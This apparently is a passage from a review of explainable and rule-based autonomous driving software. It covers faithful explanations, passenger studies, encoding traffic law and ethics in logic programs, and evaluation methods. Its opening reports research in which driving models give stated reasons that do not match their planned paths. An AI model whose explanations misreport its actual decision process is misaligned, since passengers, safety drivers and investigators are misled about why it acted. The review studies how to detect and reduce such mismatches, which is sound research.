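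*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of Alpamayo that generates the path has access to the processed camera images, the car's recent motion and the written reasoning. It can therefore find a good path from the images without using the text. Training for accuracy alone may encourage this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't match those paths. A training method that improved the match made the paths about 5 per cent less accurate.

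Using a solver doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the path. In NS-Plan, clingo's record explains the decision, but a neural network still turns that decision into a path, and the network also receives the camera data. Researchers could check the decision's effect with the test Manalu and colleagues used, by replacing `yield` with `keep_lane`, keeping the images the same, and measuring how far the path moves. In the training data for Gao and colleagues' VLA, the reasons match the paths because both came from the same planner, but the trained network's own reasons and paths may not match.

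A car could also compare its reasoning with its planned path while driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this for VLAs and notes that it is difficult because the reasons refer to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. NS-Plan's small vocabulary would make the check easier. If clingo returns `emergency_stop` and the planned speed two seconds later is still 40 kilometres an hour, an additional rule could reject the path.

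## Do the explanations help the people who receive them?

A rule that rejects paths contradicting the stated decision would keep a car's reasons consistent with its driving. A passenger might still not understand those reasons or find them useful.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the action. It is intelligible if the person who receives it can understand it, and useful if that person acts better because of it, for instance by taking the wheel in time. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. A printout of every number in a neural network is faithful, but nobody can understand it. "Slowing for traffic" is easy to understand, but the car may have slowed for another reason.

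Omeiza and Kunze write in *2.8 Explainability*, a guide for the car industry, that researchers usually test faithfulness quantitatively, for example by changing a system's input and observing how its behaviour changes. Researchers mostly test usefulness through user studies. Driving researchers have mostly run user studies, so they may know that passengers like an explanation without knowing whether it is true.

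The Dallas group has the opposite problem. An s(CASP) justification is faithful to the decision because it is the proof from which the decision came, but people may not be able to read it or use it.

### Who asks, and when?

The same explanation is unlikely to suit everyone who receives it. A passenger in a robotaxi usually can't drive the car, and mostly wants to know that nothing is wrong. A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a test car, may have a second or two to decide whether to take over. An engineer can spend days looking for the cause of a fault. An accident investigator, an insurer or a court may need an answer years later about a few seconds of driving.

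Much of the research doesn't specify who the explanation is for. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviewed 135 papers from 2018 to 2023, and only 67 named a recipient. Drivers were the recipients in 32 papers, pedestrians in 16, passengers in 8, drivers and passengers together in 7, and other vehicles in 4. The other 68 papers seemed to address technical users.

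That count doesn't include investigators or courts, and the review found too little work on explaining dangerous events afterwards. Yet Suchan and Bhatt intend this as one of the main uses of their system. Omeiza and Kunze also quote a recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that people should be able to question an automated driving system after an accident, using data stored from before, during and after it.

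Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a car more when the explanation came before the action rather than after it. People tend to want an explanation after a near-crash but care less about one in ordinary driving, where constant explanations soon become overwhelming.

### A lane merge, line by line

Kothawade and colleagues print one justification tree from AUTO-DISCERN, for the KITTI scene in which the car waits at a busy merge. The table shows the tree from the top down, with each line shortened.

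| Line of the tree | In ordinary words |
|---|---|
| `start_drive` holds for 410 and 411 | The program is choosing an action, apparently for time steps 410 and 411 |
| `suggest_action` holds for `change_lane_left` | It suggests moving left |
| `action` holds for `change_lane_left` | Moving left is one of the available actions |
| No evidence for `neg_suggest_action` | Nothing overrules the suggestion |
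| `select_action` holds for `change_lane_left` | The driving rules select the move |
| `change_lane_left_conditions` holds | There is a reason to move left |
| `intent` holds for `merge_into_left_lane` | The car's short-term goal is to merge left |
| No evidence for `neg_select_action` | Nothing forbids the move |
| `left_lane_clear` holds | The left lane is clear |
| No evidence for `neg_lane_clear`, lane 2, distance 10 | The program can't show that lane 2 is blocked within that distance |
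| No evidence for `class`, apart from four named classes | There is no object other than a bicycle, bike, car or pedestrian |

Seven of the eleven lines are about the program's own steps, and only the goal and the last three lines are about the road. An engineer may need all eleven, because a fault could be in any of them. For a passenger, they could be shortened to something like "Merging left. No traffic detected in the next lane."

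The word "detected" matters because the car concludes that the lane is clear only from a lack of evidence of traffic. A shorter version, "The next lane is clear", would also be a fair translation, because the tree contains that line, but it might make a safety driver who can see a motorcycle in the left lane doubt what they saw. The same driver would notice at once that "No traffic detected" is a mistake by the car. Even this more careful wording is accurate only if the unprinted rest of the proof rules out cars and bicycles.

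A passenger in this scene is more likely to wonder why the car isn't moving. That is a "why not" question, and some evidence suggests that answers to such questions work well. Omeiza and Kunze describe a study that compared explanations of what the car did, why it did it, why it didn't do something else, and what would have happened if things had been different. Only the group that received "why not" explanations made more positive comments about trust after the experience than before. That group also did best on tests of what people had learned about the car, except in near-misses.

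s(CASP) is well suited to questions of this kind because it can prove a negated query. An engineer could ask for a proof of `not select_action(change_lane_left,T)` while the car waits. The proof would have to show that the left lane isn't clear, so it would refer to whatever is in the lane. From this the software could produce "Waiting to merge, because a car is coming up on the left." A passenger can check that sentence by looking out of the window, which is harder with an explanation based on finding nothing. Kothawade and colleagues don't print an example of this kind.

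### What the software had concluded

The Bremen and Örebro system produces a list of events instead of a proof. Suppose a collision had happened in the street scene with the bus while the car was out of sight, and an investigator wanted to know whether the software had accounted for the hidden car. The list would show that the software still had a track for the car and placed it behind the bus.

This would help the investigator locate the fault. If there was no track, the detector had never found the car. If the list contained a missed detection, the software had stopped detecting the car even though it calculated that the car should be in plain view. If the list placed the car behind the bus, the software had the information it needed, and the investigator would next look at why the planner hadn't slowed down.

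An investigator should also want to know which explanations the solver rejected. In the bus scene, a missed detection was another possible explanation, but the list contains only the event that the solver chose. Without the alternatives and their penalties, the investigator can't tell whether the decision was close.

The event list and the justification tree would work well together. The list contains a history but no actions, and the tree gives reasons for an action at a single moment. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues divide an investigator's questions into what happened, how it happened and why, and think existing techniques can answer all three. That seems optimistic for the question of why, which they define as identifying the breach of duty. A record can show that the software had placed a car behind the bus, but deciding whether the autonomous vehicle should have slowed down requires a standard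 from outside the record.

### Where both explanations stop

Both systems explain how they reasoned about detected objects, but not why the neural network detected those objects and missed others. If a motorcycle is missing from AUTO-DISCERN's facts, the tree shows no evidence of one, and an engineer has to examine the detector to find out why it was missed.

There are tools for this, but they work differently from a proof. Many are gradient-based, meaning they work backwards through the network from its output to find which parts of the picture influenced that output most. The result is usually a heatmap laid over the picture, which might show that a network recognised a bus mainly by its windows. A heatmap doesn't give a reason in words, and it is less obvious how to use one to explain why the network never reported a motorcycle.

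Tekkesinoglu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test heatmaps, graphs and decision trees on people or build them into in-car displays. Like a decision tree, an s(CASP) justification is a technical record that somebody still has to turn into an explanation.

### What happened when people received explanations

Kothawade and colleagues report no test of their justifications with users. Evaluations of the other ASP driving systems measured things such as tracking accuracy, rule violations and computing time, and didn't test explanations with users either. Suchan and Osterloh's system, which estimates what a driver has overlooked, is the most relevant, but they had not yet measured whether it helps drivers take over more safely.

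Researchers could start with a small experiment, showing safety drivers recorded merges, including some in which the detector had missed a motorcycle. They would give half the drivers a sentence based on the justification tree and count how often each group stepped in. For now, the evidence on how explanations affect people comes from other kinds of explanation, mostly in simulators.

People don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. In a simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, drivers performed most safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but they preferred to hear only why (described in Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024, *What Did My Car Say?*).

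Trust is a poor measure of usefulness for a similar reason. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who were shown how uncertain the system was trusted it less than other drivers. They count this as a success because the drivers' trust was closer to how reliable the system was. They also count it as a benefit when an explanation of risks and plans made people less willing to take manual control, but that is a benefit only when the car's decisions are right.

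Explanations can also hinder people. In another of the studies they cite, combining spoken and visual explanations made people's decisions worse. A different team found that combining sound and pictures made drivers look at the display longer and take over early.

### Wrong explanations and anxious passengers

Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when a car drives well but its explanations are wrong. In an online study, 232 people each watched short videos of nine driving scenes, made in the CARLA simulator, in three versions. The driving was identical in all three. One version gave a correct explanation, one described the action correctly but gave a wrong reason, and one got both wrong. The researchers later dropped three of their 27 scenes because the car's driving was not perfect.

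Wrong explanations made people less comfortable about relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanation and more eager to take control. They also lowered people's opinion of the driving, although the driving hadn't changed. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, gives average confidence in the car's driving ability as 5.16 with correct explanations, 3.68 with the smaller errors and 2.84 with the larger ones, apparently on a ten-point scale. Even with correct explanations, people were at most moderately comfortable.

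The effect on driving ratings may be sensible, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. If a car stops for a pedestrian but announces that it stopped for a traffic light, a passenger has reason to wonder whether it detected the pedestrian. That worry was unfounded in the experiment because the explanations had no connection with the driving. But if an explanation accurately reflected how the software made its decision, a wrong reason would mean that the software had made a mistake, and it might make a worse one later.

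The experiment probably made the errors easy to spot, because people saw the same scene with three different explanations, whereas passengers get only one. Kaufman and colleagues also cite research outside driving in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. So people who notice a wrong explanation might trust the car too little, while those who miss the error might trust it too much. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23.6, and none of them was in a moving car.

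In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested a subtler problem, that accurately reporting what the car perceives can reveal its mistakes. In the study, 39 people wore a virtual-reality headset in a driving simulator and heard spoken explanations during the ride. Some explanations were vague enough to hide perception errors. Others were specific ("Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane"), so if the system mistook a van for a bus, the passenger would hear about a bus. One specific version contained few such errors and another contained many.

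Passengers were more anxious and felt less safe when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. It's less clear whether vague explanations are better or worse than specific ones, because the paper's abstract reports that people felt less safe with vague explanations that hid errors, but its introduction reports no significant effect of specificity on perceived safety.

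Passengers in the study couldn't take control, so they could only worry about what they learned. A safety driver or an engineer could use the same information, and Omeiza and colleagues suggest it might help remote operators decide when to take over. These different needs are a problem for the justification tree, which contains whatever class the detector assigned. A programmer could replace "bus" with "large vehicle" in the passenger's version when the difference doesn't affect the decision, and keep the original class in the log for engineers. But a vague word would hide an important error if the system had mistaken a person for a post.

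### The car that kept stopping near a traffic cone

The best evidence that explanations can improve what people do comes from a real car with a neural planner and no answer set program. Engineers at Motional, a self-driving company, and researchers at MIT developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026.

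CW-Net translates a planner's internal calculations into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and shows them on a display. Tomov (2026), one of the CW-Net paper's senior authors, explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final decision depends only on these concepts. The team therefore calls the explanations causally faithful, meaning that the concept on the display helped to cause the action. An explanation that another network wrote afterwards would not guarantee this.

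In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but when the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. With that information, the team could predict the fault and eventually fix it.

In another test, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. The safety driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that a backup safety system had stopped the car, so the caution was justified. Someone watching only the car's behaviour would have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists.

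Kenny and colleagues describe three of these individual cases in all, and they also ran an online study with 120 people. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that safety drivers on a private track predicted the car's behaviour more accurately with the explanations, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. Predicting the car's behaviour is a better test than trust, because a prediction can be wrong. Tomov reports that adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent compared with leading planners.

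The claim of faithfulness warrants caution because, in the preprint, CW-Net was not very accurate at recognising its concepts, and one of the three road cases used a less faithful version of the network. A concept can also help cause an action and still have a misleading name. For example, if the signal labelled "close to cyclist" also responds to parked motorbikes, it may have made the car brake for a motorbike, but a driver who reads the label will look for a cyclist.

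AUTO-DISCERN would probably have helped with the traffic cone too. It could stop for an imaginary vehicle only if that vehicle were among its facts, and the vehicle would then appear in the justification tree. As with CW-Net, the engineers would still have to find out where the vehicle came from. Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's training data, a diagnosis the engineers had to make themselves because the display could not show it.

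### What "human-centred" means in practice

Everyday words such as *behind* and *during*, which the Bremen and Örebro group favours, make an explanation easier to understand. The experiments with people suggest that whether it helps also depends on who receives it, what they can do about it and what they already know.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, focus on what the driver already knows. Suppose a car slows down for a pedestrian who is about to cross. An explanation adds nothing and takes up attention if the driver has been watching the pedestrian, but it could prevent an accident if the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian. The researchers propose using eye-tracking to tell the two cases apart.

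Suchan and Osterloh's system already works in much this way, so by this standard it's the most human-centred of the ASP systems.

Rakotonirainy and colleagues also want to change who decides what an explanation contains. They cite a review of 59 studies, which found that developers mostly decide this with little involvement from users. AUTO-DISCERN is an example, because the wording of its justification comes from the names programmers gave to their rules. Rakotonirainy's team is instead analysing recordings of 37 experienced drivers, some of them driving instructors, who described their reasoning aloud on real roads. They plan to turn the drivers' ways of explaining into templates and test these on passengers. An instructor describing the merge would probably mention the gap in the traffic, which doesn't appear in AUTO-DISCERN's printed tree.

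## Can written rules make a car's decisions lawful and ethical?

A car's explanation of a decision can be faithful, easy to understand and useful to the passenger even if the decision was illegal or inconsiderate. Both research groups think written rules also help make the decisions themselves lawful and considerate, but they differ greatly in what they claim the rules can achieve.

Suchan and Bhatt have the more modest aim of letting people question a car about what happened, diagnose its faults and regulate its software. The 20 propositions they cite come from the 2017 report of an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry. Some are concrete enough to check. For example, protecting people comes before protecting animals or property, and when a crash is unavoidable, the software may not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition.

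If a car decides by written rules, an inspector can search them for any condition that mentions age, whereas a neural network contains no comparable rules to search. The search wouldn't show whether the car treats everyone alike, because its detector might miss children more often than adults even if no rule mentions children. But an outsider can run this check without relying on the manufacturer's word.

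Kothawade and colleagues write twice that AUTO-DISCERN is "provably ethical", and they say in their abstract that the ethics of its decisions "can be ensured". The German commission, however, held that nobody can program a car to resolve a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, in a way that is beyond ethical question.

### A van, a solid line and a cyclist

Most ethical choices on the road are duller than that. Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way road, and the car can get past only by crossing a solid centre line. A cyclist just ahead is about to move out around the van as well. A small clingo program for this case might look like this:

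```
1 { do(wait) ; do(cross) } 1 :- van_ahead.

unsafe   :- not -oncoming.
unsafe   :- not -cyclist_near.
unlawful :- solid_line, not excused.
excused  :- police_waving.

#minimize { 1@3,danger : do(cross), unsafe ;
            1@2,law    : do(cross), unlawful ;
            1@1,delay  : do(wait) }.
```

The car must either wait or cross. The two rules for `unsafe` use the stricter negation, so crossing counts as unsafe until the car has positive evidence that the opposite lane is empty and that no cyclist is close. Crossing a solid line is unlawful by default, except when a police officer is waving traffic through. In the last statement, the number after each `@` is a priority, so Clingo avoids danger first, then lawbreaking, then delay.

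The right-hand column of this table shows what happens if the programmer swaps the 2 and the 1, so that avoiding delay outranks obeying the law.

| What the car has established | Law above delay | Delay above law |
|---|---|---|
| The line is solid, the opposite lane is empty, the cyclist is close | Wait | Wait |
| The line is solid, the opposite lane is empty, the cyclist has gone | Wait | Cross |
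| As above, and an officer is waving traffic through | Cross | Cross |
| An officer is waving, but a lorry hides the opposite lane | Wait | Wait |
| The line is broken, the opposite lane is empty, the cyclist has gone | Cross | Cross |

In four of the five rows, the facts lead to the same action under either ranking. In the other row, the action depends on which ranking someone entered.

The law-first car will wait behind the van for as long as the van stays parked. The programmer could add an exception for a van that hasn't moved for a set time, such as a minute, but would have to choose that time. In Britain, the Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Adding `excused :- stationary_van` would change the car's decision from "Wait" to "Cross" without changing the ranking. So an apparent clash between the law and good sense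 may only mean that the written rules omit part of the law.

Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to…*, objects that hard-wired rules leave a car with no course of action when every option does some harm. That is true of a program that forbids each harm, since it may have no answer set. The van program penalises harms instead, so it always returns an action.

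The answer may still be a bad one. If a runaway lorry is coming up behind, waiting is dangerous too. If the programmer adds a penalty of 1 for that danger, two dangerous options tie at the top rank, and clingo chooses between two possible injuries based on the road markings. To avoid this, the programmer has to specify how dangerous each option is. Narayanan wants to do this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Clingo can do it with larger and smaller penalties, but both methods need somebody to supply the numbers.

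### What a proof would have to show

The van program is small enough to check in every possible scene. There are 16, because four things can vary: whether the line is solid, whether an officer is waving, whether the car has shown that the opposite lane is empty, and whether it has shown that no cyclist is close. The law-first version crosses in three scenes, and never when crossing counts as unsafe or unlawful. With the ranks swapped, the car crosses in four scenes and breaks the law in one of them.

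A proof for a whole driving system would have the same form. Somebody must first state which actions are acceptable in each scene. The proof must then show that, for every scene F,

if R ∪ F ⊨ do(A), then A ∈ Acceptable(F)

where R is the set of driving rules. It also depends on the facts in F matching the road, and on the car carrying out the action correctly.

Kothawade and colleagues print at least part of the rules, R, but never define Acceptable(F). They ran the rules on selected scenes, gave no argument that covers every scene, and assumed that the facts were correct. Their justification tree proves only that one action follows from the rules in one scene. It doesn't show that the action is lawful or ethical, because a program that made cars drive on the pavement would produce equally valid trees.

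Traffic law is an obvious choice for the missing standard, but the printed rules would probably fail it because none of them checks whether the line beside the car is solid. If a fallen branch is ahead and the lane to the left is clear, the rules select a lane change whatever the marking, unless an unprinted rule prevents it.

On a more charitable reading, "provably ethical" may just mean that a person can inspect the proof behind each decision and judge whether the decision was ethical. That would be an advantage over a neural network, but Suchan and Bhatt promise the same thing in more modest terms.

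A proper proof would also be much harder for a realistic program. Forty yes-or-no facts make more than a trillion scenes, too many to check one at a time. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, describes two established alternatives. Model checking, which explores the states a system can reach, can take a lot of computing power. Theorem proving, which derives the required property from a logical description of the system, often needs human help. AUTO-DISCERN would be a fairly good candidate for either method because its rules stay fixed while the car drives. For software that learns new rules or goals, Costantini proposes adding checks that run during operation and trigger a countermeasure when the software breaks a stated requirement.

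Both kinds of checking need that requirement to be written down. Costantini quotes other researchers who call writing the requirements the biggest obstacle to checking software while it runs, and AUTO-DISCERN lacks this step.

### Turning the Highway Code into logic

Traffic law, at least, is already written down, and researchers have translated more of it than the Californian junction rules or the three Highway Code checks that Dagda and colleagues used in training. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) analyses all 307 rules of the Highway Code and implements the advice for cars as 313 rules in Prolog. It finds an implicit ranking in the Highway Code, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent signs, and permanent signs override everyday rules. The `police_waving` exception in the van program follows this ranking,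 so the programmer didn't have to invent the exception.

The Highway Code also distinguishes "must", which has the force of law, from "should", which doesn't. When two "should" rules conflict, the 2022 system allows the car to follow either or neither. The Highway Code doesn't resolve the conflict, so the manufacturer has to decide.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, work with the code's rules on junctions. They write them in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog, so a lawyer can read the same rule that the car runs. They also separate noticing a possible offence from judging it. In their simulation, a roadside monitor logs any vehicle that moves through a red light. A second program, the validator, then asks whether the vehicle was allowed to do so. In ASP notation, the validator's rules are roughly:

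```
mitigated(V,A)  :- potential_violation(V,A), may(V,A).
punishable(V,A) :- potential_violation(V,A), not may(V,A).
```

V is the vehicle and A is the action. An ambulance may pass the red light as long as doing so doesn't directly cause an accident, so its violation is mitigated. An ordinary car has no such permission, so its violation is punishable.

Negation as failure is less dangerous in the validator than in a moving car. If the validator has no record that a vehicle was an ambulance, it will report a punishable offence, which the ambulance service can appeal. A moving car that fails to detect a cyclist could hit them before anyone can correct the error.

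Sartor and colleagues demonstrate the system on a map with three roads and two junctions and assume all sensor readings are correct. They don't measure how often its verdicts agree with those of a lawyer or a court.

### Vague words

One of the translated rules requires a driver to stop at a stop sign and then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". A program can easily check whether a car stopped, but it can't check for a safe gap until someone defines one in seconds or metres. Phrases such as "take extra care" are even harder to check.

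AUTO-DISCERN has the same difficulty with the word "reasonable", because the `reasonable_speed` in its speed rule is just a number that a programmer entered.

Human drivers manage with vague rules, and courts settle the disputed cases individually, with time to consider what the driver could see. But a programmer has to settle thousands of future cases in advance. One advantage of writing down a number, such as the gap a car needs before it pulls out, is that other people can find it and object to it. A learned planner also keeps some typical gap, but nobody chose it, and an engineer has to run the planner many times to find out what it is.

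Even a perfect translation of the written rules wouldn't settle whether the manufacturer is liable after a crash. Sartor and colleagues argue that at Levels 4 and 5 the burden falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers, who would be liable if the car performed worse than a person taking due care. A car could obey every "must" in the Highway Code and still fail that test, for example by not slowing down as it passes a group of small children on the kerb.

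### Who caused the fall?

Breaking a rule is also different from causing harm. Suppose the car crosses the line and passes too close to the cyclist, and at the same moment the van's driver opens a door in the cyclist's path. Either alone would have made the cyclist swerve and fall.

Under a simple test of causation, an action caused the fall only if the fall would not have happened without it. Either the close pass or the door would have been enough to cause the fall, so by this test neither driver caused it, which can't be right.

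*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) uses a better test, taken from the legal scholar Richard Wright. An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The close pass and the cyclist's position were together sufficient for the fall, but the position alone would not have been, so the pass was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the door, so it was also a cause.

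Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on timing. In one of their examples, a factory's waste water pollutes a lake so badly that a village's treatment plant can't clean the water. A few hours later, another factory doubles the pollution. Only the earlier discharge caused the village to lose its water, but if the factories had discharged at the same time, both would have been causes. Likewise, if the door had knocked the cyclist down before the car arrived, the close pass would not have caused the fall.

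Sarmiento and colleagues translate their definition of causation into a logic program and prove that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program finds every cause the definition recognises and no others. AUTO-DISCERN has no such proof. Sarmiento and colleagues' proof doesn't show that the definition is right. It also assumes that the world changes in discrete steps and that outcomes are certain, whereas an investigator may not know whether the close pass alone would have made the cyclist swerve.

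A person can also cause harm without deserving blame. The parked van is a cause of the fall too by this test, since the cyclist moved out only because of it. But its driver did something wrong only if parking there was illegal, which a separate rule determines.

### Teaching a program right from wrong

When the law gives no answer, a programmer might turn to moral philosophy. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) survey attempts to write ethical theories as logic programs, several of them in ASP. They argue that ASP suits ethics because ethical rules are defaults, which hold unless an exception applies. "Keep your promises" is such a rule, and so is "don't cross a solid line".

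Some of the programs that Dyoub and colleagues describe follow a single principle, such as maximising pleasure, while others weigh several duties against one another. MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical dilemmas, gives each duty a weight, scores each possible action by how well it satisfies the weighted duties, and recommends the action with the highest total. Dyoub and colleagues conclude that none of the existing systems seems fully convincing.

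They would combine written rules with inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces readable rules from a few examples. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), by the same three researchers, shows how this works for a customer-service chatbot. A trainer labels as unethical an answer that claims, without evidence, that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. The program generalises from this single case to a rule that every answer is unethical. When the trainer then labels a well-supported answer as acceptable, the program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence.

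The next answer is labelled unethical because it exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief. The one after it exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and is labelled acceptable. That single label implied that exploiting emotions could be acceptable, so the learner now has one rule against unsupported claims and another against spreading false beliefs, but none about emotions. The researchers had said they also wanted to teach the chatbot not to manipulate customers through fear or sadness.

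A car that learned from labelled overtakes could go wrong in the same way. If the trainer approved one quick, lawful pass in which the cyclist was visibly frightened, the car might learn rules that ignore whether cyclists are frightened. If those rules were readable, someone could at least notice the omission and add another example, though the rules would still depend on who labelled the examples.

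### Eighteen experts and a double yellow line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented a case much like the van example to 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. An automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

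Only one expert, the only one with a background in law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six thought it should overtake. They argued that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable, that a queue behind the car creates other risks, and that passengers won't accept a car that drives so cautiously. Several others predicted that the human driver would take control and overtake anyway. One said that overtaking would be legal in Britain if the cyclist was riding below 10 miles an hour.

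Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but may depart from it within careful limits when it conflicts with something more important. And if strict obedience would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety doesn't suffer. In the van program, this third guideline comes close to ranking the avoidance of delay above obeying the law.

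The six-to-one split can't be treated as a vote, because the questions asked what the car would do, and the experts who said what it should do were volunteering an opinion. The researchers also didn't interview the police, or anyone specifically as a cyclist.

A more serious problem is that the guidelines treat safety and the law as separate considerations, although the solid line in this case was itself a safety measure. Road authorities often paint such lines where drivers can't see far enough to overtake. The car may see only a short stretch of the opposite lane in those places, so a judgment that the lane is empty is least reliable there. The van program has the same flaw. Its rule for `-oncoming` should require a longer clear view when the line is solid, so that the line counts as evidence of danger as well as a legal barrier.

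In the journal version of the study, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) now put the safety of vulnerable road users, such as the cyclist, above everything else. The safety of the whole traffic system and obedience to regulations are important but conditional, and other values count only when safety isn't compromised. This ranking rules out an argument that the earlier wording might have allowed, that squeezing past a cyclist is justified because it keeps the traffic behind moving safely.

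In a doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), Suryana turns such reasons into a form that software can use. A supervisory layer assesses the paths that an existing planner proposes, so engineers don't have to design a new controller. Kimbrell chose a similar arrangement to correct a car's perception.

### Lawful, but frightening

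A car can obey the law and keep everyone safe but still behave badly. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that passes cyclists at a legal distance but close enough to intimidate them. The car has a goal of avoiding discomfort to others, but it doesn't detect the cyclists' discomfort, so it doesn't detect that this goal conflicts with its goal of arriving quickly.

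They suggest that engineers can improve the car's beliefs by teaching it to recognise signs of discomfort, restrict its behaviour by disabling close passes, or change its goals so that leaving more room matters more than saving time. They also propose showing cyclists simulated passes under varying conditions to find out what bothers them. This could reveal problems that a rule about distance would miss, such as noise or splashing water.

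Rakow and colleagues propose "value-aligned operational design domains" for conflicts that the car shouldn't settle alone. An ordinary operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which a car can drive itself safely. A value-aligned one also specifies which goals the car may trade off against each other and when it must pass the decision to somebody else. In their example, a car on a motorway may decide how to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic, and the driver has accepted a journey up to 20 per cent longer. If the car predicts with 85 per cent confidence that it will exceed this limit, it must ask the driver.

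The car could handle the van in the same way. After a set time, it would ask a remote operator whether to cross the line, explaining that the opposite lane looks empty but the marking forbids it. A person who can be held responsible would then make the choice. This works for a parked van because nothing bad happens during the call. There is no time for a call in the example from AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), where a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to choose between braking in a straight line, swerving towards a barrier and swerving towards oncoming traffic. Somebody has to rank those options beforehand, and the German propositions offer only partial guidance, which is that people come before animals.

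Rakow and colleagues describe a design but haven't tested it in a car. They also leave open who should have the final say over the ranking. Dyoub and colleagues would have competent judges or ethicists decide. In AUTO-DISCERN, the programmers chose the rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) is among the recent attempts to systematically translate traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog. This may reduce programmers' influence over how the law is interpreted, but it can't help in situations the law doesn't cover.

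If legislators could agree on a ranking, they could publish it, as they already do for police directions and road signs, and written rules would make it fairly easy to check that a car follows it. Rakow and colleagues say that how to define a car's moral failure is still an open question, and without that definition nobody can write down Acceptable(F).

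## Do these systems make cars drive better?

Bad driving is easier to define than moral failure in a car, which has no settled definition. A car drives badly if it hits things, nearly hits them, breaks traffic rules, stops without need or fails to complete its trips. Researchers have to count all of these outcomes together because a car can do better on one by doing worse on another. For example, a car that never moves has no collisions, but it also completes no trips.

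Needless stops are hard to count. California records a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stands still for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. But Waymo (2026) pointed out in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that nobody can be sure the help was necessary in every case without reviewing each stop.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most researchers measure something easier than driving outcomes. The easiest measure is per-frame accuracy, the share of video frames that the software interprets correctly. An open-loop test compares the software's plans or decisions with a recording or a set of correct answers. In a closed-loop simulation, the software drives a simulated car, and its actions affect what happens next. Use on real roads is the most direct test of whether these systems make cars drive better, but it also costs the most.

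| System | Strongest published test | Did the test isolate the effect of the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Suchan and colleagues, hidden road users | Accuracy on recorded video | Yes, against a very simple tracker |
| Kimbrell and colleagues, corrected perception | Accuracy on simulated video | Yes |
| AUTO-DISCERN | Open-loop, on hand-labelled frames | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Open-loop, in simulation | Partly |
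| Dagda and colleagues | Open-loop, on simulated pictures | Partly |
| Karimi and Duggirala | Closed-loop simulation, judged by eye | No |
| Wei and AbdAlmageed | Closed-loop simulation | No |
| Saz and colleagues | Closed-loop simulation | No |

The two controlled comparisons measured accuracy rather than driving performance. None of the three closed-loop tests compared the car with a version that differed only in its rules, so they can't show whether the rules improved driving. Suchan and Osterloh's system has run in a real car, but it only advises a human driver.

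### More accurate, same braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a stopped lorry 80 metres ahead. The planner starts to brake at 40 metres, and the car stops 5 metres short of the lorry. Over 100 frames, the detector misses the lorry 15 times, always when the lorry is more than 50 metres away. A rule layer that corrects all 15 mistakes raises accuracy from 85 to 100 per cent, but the car still brakes at the same moment and stops in the same place.

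Now suppose the detector misses the lorry only in the ten frames after the car reaches 40 metres. Its accuracy rises from the original 85 per cent to 90, but the car brakes a second late and has to decelerate at about 4.6 metres per second squared instead of 2.8.

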